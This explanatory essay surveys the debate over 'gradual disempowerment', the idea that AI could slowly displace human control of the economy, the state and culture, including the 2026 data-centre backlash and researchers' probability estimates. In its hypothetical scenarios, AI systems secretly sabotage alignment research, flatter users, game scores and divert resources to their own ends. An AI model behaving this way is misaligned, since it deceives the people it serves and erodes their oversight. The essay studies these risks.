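Davidson asked why the three systems would not keep one another healthy, since they start out in reasonable shape. A co-author of the paper replied that the feedback could run either way, and that the most worrying version involves culture more than money. If people come to believe that handing power to AI quickly is good, they may not use the wealth and votes they still have to prevent it. Davidson granted that ordinary economic competition could push culture in that direction. The paper identifies ways for harm to spread between systems, but it doesn't compare them with the forces that might contain it.

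### Backlash

In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), the philosopher Petr Jedlička argues that those opposing forces are the main thing missing from gradual scenarios, which contain only feedback that makes the danger worse and treat the public as onlookers. Past disruption provoked organised resistance. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. Many of those now at risk are skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise, as Hollywood writers did in their 2023 strike over AI and other issues. Fear of advanced AI might even provoke a reaction strong enough to redirect its development before it arrives, which Jedlička calls a "social singularity".

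He also doubts that the process would be the same everywhere. The European Union has stronger protections for workers than the United States, and China's government has tighter control over companies. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that states that hold back lose ground to their competitors.

"Gradual Disempowerment" discusses revolt but predicts that AI policing would contain it. Its argument therefore depends on timing, because resistance would have to succeed before governments can do without human police. Jedlička's examples don't show whether it could, since the machine-breakers had little lasting effect. He concedes that a failed uprising could strengthen the existing order, and that events might follow the gradual scenario for years before unrest interrupted them.

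The US midterm elections of November 2026 allow a partial test. Data centres, which house the computers AI runs on, became a prominent campaign issue, and Democratic-aligned groups spent $140 million on advertising against them, according to Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026). *The Midterms' Biggest Loser is a Political Lesson* (Slade, Stockton et al., 2026), published by an advocacy outlet, reports that 44 of 47 local measures to restrict data centres passed, with 77 per cent of votes in favour.

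The AI industry tried to turn money into political influence, much as Kulveit and colleagues describe, but had little success. Hashim (2026) reports in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that Leading the Future, a campaign group backed by OpenAI's president, lost the only competitive race it entered. The defeated Republican in that race, for the Senate in South Carolina, had received $4.5 million from the AI industry.

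It is less clear how much AI contributed to the Democrats' large national victory. Newsweek found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans known by the next day to have lost had records favourable to AI. But Republicans were much friendlier to data centres than Democrats, so the figure is weak evidence unless the Republicans who kept their seats had less favourable records. GZERO Media's *Three takeaways from the US midterm elections* (2026) attributed the victory to living costs, the war in Iran and deportations, while The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* attributed it partly to anxiety about AI. Hashim thinks AI decided votes only in certain local races and ballot measures. The local measures counted by Slade and colleagues drew about 266,000 votes in total, while more than 100 million people usually vote in US midterms.

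Even so, the public was not passive, which supports Jedlička's argument. People noticed a cost of AI, organised against it and won. But their complaints were mostly about electricity bills, water and tax breaks, and a town that bans a data centre can still lose jobs to AI running somewhere else. Revell (2026) reports in *How Democrats’ midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI* that analysts expect AI investment to stay strong in 2027.

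These voters also still do most of the work, pay taxes and staff the police. Kulveit and colleagues predict that resistance will fail once people no longer do these things, so an election held before then can't test the prediction. Such an election can affect whether that point arrives, if voters secure lasting limits while they still have leverage. Hashim expects Congress to pass a bill in early 2027 requiring the most powerful models to be tested and approved, though President Trump could veto it.

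## Whether aligned AI and coordination would prevent it

Most objections to gradual disempowerment assume that people will have AI working for them, for example to invest their savings or to warn a president that a plan would leave the office powerless. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, generalized this argument in reply to the 2025 paper. Suppose developers can build AI that faithfully does what one particular person wants, at little extra cost. Shareholders, directors and ministers could then ask their AI how a proposed law or company structure would affect their own influence, and they would reject any that left them with none. Greenblatt thinks selfishness would be enough for some people to stay in charge, even if they didn't cooperate.

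The argument draws on Christiano's strategy-stealing assumption, which holds that whatever an AI could do to gain influence for its own ends, an equally capable AI could do on a person's behalf. People who begin with 99 per cent of the world's resources should therefore keep roughly that share, provided they save as much as their rivals do. Christiano also suggested that if AIs acting as chief executives truly served their shareholders, they would see a slow disaster coming and agree to avoid it.

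Greenblatt grants that power might still become extremely unequal and that runaway industry might destroy most of the natural world. He claims only that some people would remain in control, and says the typical person shouldn't find this reassuring.

### Whom the AI would serve

Kulveit replies that companies and governments develop and deploy most AI, and that nobody is seriously trying to align it to individual people. He expects AI to serve institutions, and he thinks institutions direct their leaders about as much as their leaders direct them. A prime minister, for example, pursues some personal aims and avoids flagrant harm to citizens, but also helps keep the state powerful and gets status and money in return.

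Even an honest AI adviser might then be of little use. Kulveit imagines one telling its user that people are losing control and that only a massive reform of government would stop this. The adviser says it can't help with such a reform because government overseers are watching it, and offers mental health advice instead.

Greenblatt thinks people with power are too shrewd to let gradual disempowerment happen. In his view, a company exists to enrich its shareholders, so its directors would have to be very careless to hand it to an AI none of them could redirect. Kulveit responds with the case of governments in a comment under *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. If the US government's AI serves the state as a whole, he argues, officials will end up rubber-stamping its decisions. If it serves particular people, such as the president, the republic becomes a personal dictatorship, which he expects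 both the state and its citizens to fight. Davidson asked why officials wouldn't foresee the first outcome and change the AI's goals. He also asked why an AI loyal to the state wouldn't pursue the state's formal purposes, such as protecting its people.

Davidson's first question is hard to answer for a company with one controlling owner. It is easier for a democracy, because the checks that stop one person from seizing the government's AI also make it hard for any one person to correct it. David Duvenaud, another of the paper's authors, gives the example of a government that deploys a slightly superhuman AI for its own use. Some officials want it to care about world peace and others want it to put the country first, so it gets muddled instructions, which rival factions then compete to edit. It ends up promoting the growth of one power structure, and everyone else is permanently marginalised.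 Greenblatt agreed that AI aligned to a target so badly at odds with humanity's interests could cause an existential catastrophe. He and Duvenaud differ on this point mainly over how likely people are to choose such a target.

### Whether loyal AI could stop a race

Duvenaud accepts that an AI loyal to one person would look for a way out of a harmful race, but he worries that there may be no easy one. Each competitor might be better off if all of them held back, but none can do so alone without falling behind. If agreement is difficult enough to reach, people could "walk into a trap with eyes wide open".

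Duvenaud gives the example of several local governments in an arms race, each with its own AI diplomat. The diplomats might negotiate a settlement, but they might also race to make binding threats first. Governments with weaker diplomats might reject any complicated deal for fear that it would disempower them later. Duvenaud considers it an open empirical question whether collective problems get easier or harder to solve when everyone becomes smarter together.

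Greenblatt points out that corruption and failed cooperation usually waste resources or transfer them between people, and he doesn't see why they would transfer resources to machines. This seems right for an arms race in which each side keeps control of its own weapons.

Duvenaud's closest analogy for his worry is about monkeys who live in a valuable forest beside a city. Some of the monkeys have loyal human advocates, while other humans in the city work only for their own growth. The advocates can't always earn as much as these independent humans, because they also have monkeys to look after. They become a small and weak constituency, and eventually even the monkeys with index funds have to sell their land and go broke paying rent. The analogy depends on the independent humans, who correspond to AI systems that work for no person. Greenblatt's argument assumes that there will be few such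 systems, or that they will have no lasting advantage.

Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop a safety promise is a small test of whether one competitor can hold back alone. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company had promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its AI reached the next level of capability. One executive explained that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The replacement, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), begins with recommendations for the whole industry and has an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

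This fits Duvenaud's view that holding back alone puts a company at a disadvantage. But a company that won't promise to pause can still choose to, and competition is a convenient reason for dropping a burdensome promise. Semafor adds that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no company could slow down without help from regulators. If they are right, a government could greatly reduce the disadvantage by requiring restraint from all the companies it regulates, though they would still face foreign competitors.

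### One-time and lasting costs

David Krueger, also an author of the paper, argues that the race itself removes people from control. If AI can simulate a meeting in seconds, an organisation that waits hours or weeks for its human members to decide will lose to one that doesn't. He imagines two teams of people and AI. The reckless team tells its AI to make the team as powerful as possible by the end of the week. The careful team gives its AI the same instruction but adds that the human members must stay in charge. If only the more powerful team survives, Krueger expects it to be the reckless one, with its human members no longer in control.

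Greenblatt questions whether only one team can survive and whether the careful team would be much slower. The careful team's AI could make every decision without consulting anyone and still let people choose how to spend the proceeds. Keeping those people alive would be cheap, since feeding everyone on Earth costs about 1 per cent of GDP today.

He accepts that a careful company would be at a disadvantage if alignment were still unsolved, and gives an example with two companies. The careful company is equally likely to start anywhere from three months behind its rival to three months ahead, so without any delay it wins half the time. If it spends a month on safety, it wins only when it starts more than a month ahead, which happens one time in three. If that month has a 50 per cent chance of producing aligned AI, people keep control in one case out of six. That is a third of the company's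 chance of winning without the delay, but the reduction happens only once, and Greenblatt would call it ordinary misalignment.

Krueger expects the alignment tax to recur. An obedient AI might offer to build a successor that will win the competition but has only a 90 per cent chance of being aligned, and the user might accept. If people took seven such gambles, and the odds were independent, the chance that all seven successors were aligned would be about 48 per cent. Krueger also expects that checking whether an AI is aligned will remain expensive, so people who skip the checks will keep gaining on those who don't.

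A simple formula, offered only as an illustration, shows how much depends on whether the tax recurs. Let H be the resources that people direct, including through AI that works for them, and A the resources that AI systems direct towards other ends. H₀ and A₀ are the starting amounts. If A grows faster than H by a rate g, then after t years the human share is

1 / (1 + (A₀/H₀)e^(gt)).

Suppose people start with 99 per cent.

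| Growth gap (g) | Years until the human share falls to half | Human share after 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 10% a year | 46 | 0.4% |
| 2% a year | 230 | 93% |
| 0.2% a year | 2,300 | 99% |

By contrast, if people lose a tenth of their resources to AI systems only once, and both sides then grow at the same rate, the human share falls to about 89 per cent and stays there.

People's wealth can grow more slowly than that of competing AI systems if people spend more of their returns, even when aligned AI is just as productive. Suppose both sides earn 20 per cent a year and the AI systems reinvest everything. If people spend 1 per cent of their returns, their growth rate is 0.2 percentage points lower. If they spend half, it is 10 points lower. A fixed standard of living would take up a smaller share of returns as people grew richer, so the gap would shrink. Christiano gives an example in which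 people put a tenth of their resources into influencing the long-term future, while an AI with 1 per cent of the world's resources puts in everything. The AI might then end up with about 10 per cent of the influence. He treats this as a one-time loss, which holds only if people reinvest whatever that tenth earns.

By the same formula, if A₀ is zero and nobody later hands resources over, the human share stays at 100 per cent however large g is, so Greenblatt's critics have to show that at least one of those conditions fails. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, the economist Tyler Cowen assumed something like this when he responded to the paper. On this view, every AI has a human owner, who therefore controls it. Mowshowitz thinks this is plainly false, because many people will choose to let AI act on its own, and those who don't will lose to those who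 do. But that doesn't answer Davidson's point that people can let an AI run a business unsupervised and still keep the profits.

### Advice that people don't want

Steve Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, has mixed feelings about Greenblatt's argument. He doubts it partly because an AI that serves people's wishes won't give them foresight they don't want, an idea he calls the conservation of wisdom. Hugo Chávez could have consulted the world's best economists, who would have told him that price controls would be bad for Venezuela. Byrnes sees no reason to think Chávez would have treated an AI adviser differently. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, US officials prevented people from being tested. Byrnes suspects that if they had had AI assistants, junior officials would have asked about the standard procedure and senior ones about how to avoid embarrassment.

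Developers could build AI that puts a user's long-term interests ahead of their wish to be left alone. But the developers would then be deciding which of the user's wishes matter most. The AI would also be steering people by design, so it would be less clear that they were still in control.

Strategy-stealing offers a partial answer, since people who listen to good advice can keep their share even if others squander theirs. If only 1 per cent listen, far fewer people shape the future, but some still do. This works better for wealth than for agreements, because if half the governments in a race ignore their advisers and refuse to sign a treaty, the race continues for everyone.

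Davidson suggests that AI advisers are less likely to warn people about relative disempowerment than about absolute disempowerment. People also have much more reason to listen to such warnings when their lives are at stake. If Davidson is right, the conservation of wisdom supports the milder version of the hypothesis better than the version that ends in extinction.

### Waiting for the problem to appear

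Davidson also doubts that the level of alignment the hypothesis needs would last. He thinks gradual disempowerment is most distinctive when AI is somewhat misaligned with the people it serves but isn't seeking power. In that situation, millions of AI systems, each thinking more than 100 times as fast as a person, could spend years on alignment research. Each generation would improve the next if the systems were aligned enough to make progress, but if they were secretly sabotaging the work, the danger would be power-seeking AI. He allows for one exception, similar to Christiano's story about proxies, in which AI earns good scores without really helping and without hiding its failure.

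A slow problem also gives people time to study it and respond, which a sudden takeover may not. Davidson therefore favours leaving most of the work on gradual disempowerment until later. He adds that handing decisions to well-aligned AI might be good, and compares insisting on human control to letting a ten-year-old make big decisions. People could benefit from such a handover and still lose influence, unless they could take the decisions back.

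Kulveit thinks critics often avoid the hard part of the problem by playing what he calls a shell game. When told that people will lose economic power, they answer that the state will redistribute wealth. When told that the state may stop responding to citizens, they point to culture and democratic institutions, and when he raises doubts about culture, they return to economics or government. Each answer is reasonable, but each relies more heavily on a system that AI is also weakening. He thinks the hope that future AI will solve the problem avoids it in the same way. By the time such AI exists, weaker AI will already have changed the institutions that decide whom the future AI serves.

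This is a good reply to anyone who plans to wait, because people may lose the influence they need to respond in the meantime. It is weaker against Greenblatt, whose argument relies in every field on AI that represents the people who hold power.

### A story in which everyone loses

One commenter, who considered power concentration more likely, asked the paper's authors for a simple story in which each step seems plausible and no human ends up in charge. Davidson tried to write one, making the best case he could for the other side.

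In his story, about 20 companies and several blocs of countries develop advanced AI, and hundreds of smaller firms adapt it for customers. The most competitive systems are misaligned with their users but don't seek power. To compete at all, people must deploy AI that gives them a little value and diverts the rest, more than 99 per cent, to its own pursuits. People come to excuse this. Some adopt successionism, the view that it is fine or even good for AI to replace humanity, and others stop caring about anything more than 20 years away. Users prefer AI that plays down the danger. A minority keeps investing carefully, but its share shrinks.

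Leaders can see the problem and still fail to agree, because there are hundreds of them, with ideologies that deny anything is wrong, and they don't expect to die. Before two countries' AIs could trust each other, each would have to inspect the other's training data and code, but neither country will allow that because the inspecting AI might pass on secrets.

Davidson found this coherent but unlikely, partly because he expects far fewer people to be in charge. He also noted that cultures often change radically as older generations die, which won't happen if people live much longer. One of the paper's authors replied that older people usually lose their influence well before they die, as they leave work and fall out of touch.

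Davidson then tried to describe how gradual disempowerment could happen even with alignment solved. In his scenario, companies know how to make AI truthful but sell flattering AI because customers prefer it, and then deceive themselves about what they are selling. Eventually even their own staff have no truthful AI to advise them. He found this more convincing than he had expected. Still, AI has to be truthful where customers can check its answers, and he thinks that truthfulness might carry over to other subjects. Companies would also have strong reasons to keep a truthful model for themselves.

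### How likely the participants think it is

Davidson guesses that scenarios in which everyone is disempowered even though alignment is solved are "10X less likely" than extreme power concentration or a catastrophe caused by misalignment. The probability this implies depends on the estimate for those other dangers. Someone who put them at 30 per cent would put these scenarios at 3 per cent.

Another participant put the chance of something like gradual disempowerment, or extreme power concentration with the loss of democracy, at about 40 per cent, and the chance of a direct takeover by scheming AI, after allowing for countermeasures, at about 10 per cent. The 40 per cent figure is closer to Davidson's estimate than it looks, because it includes power concentration, which Davidson considers much more likely than the disempowerment of everyone.

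Zvi gives no figure but treats gradual disempowerment as the default outcome if humanity survives earlier dangers from AI. He also quotes a researcher known as Davidad, who expected an irrecoverable loss of control within one to five years and extinction in 10 to 20. These timelines are guesses, but they matter for Davidson's advice to wait, because a process that people couldn't reverse after five years would leave little time for study.

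### What people could do about it

Kulveit and colleagues propose four kinds of remedy. One is for researchers to measure how much influence people still have, so that a decline is visible early. This would also help Davidson's plan, since people can't respond to a problem they haven't noticed. Zvi asks what anyone would do after finding a decline.

The paper also proposes limits on AI. Governments could tax revenue from AI progressively, require human oversight of important decisions, and restrict AI systems' ownership of assets. Social norms could discourage people from using AI that is too autonomous. Zvi expects some people to act as fronts for AI systems, and doubts that overseers would help if they couldn't follow a decision and might lose their jobs for delaying it. A country that adopted strict limits alone would be at a lasting disadvantage of the kind Krueger describes, so these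 remedies depend on agreement between rival countries.

A third group of remedies would strengthen people's influence. The paper suggests faster and more representative democratic processes, AI whose output people can understand, and better forecasting, for example with prediction markets. It also suggests AI delegates that argue faithfully for a person's interests. Greenblatt expects something similar to protect people, but Duvenaud says even fully aligned delegates might not solve collective problems in people's favour.

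The last proposal in "Gradual Disempowerment" is research into "ecosystem alignment", or how to keep a whole civilisation of people, institutions and AI systems serving human values. This research would draw on ecology, economics and the study of complex systems, but it has no method yet. The paper acknowledges that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment, and that it lacks a convincing picture of how people could keep meaningful influence alongside highly capable AI.
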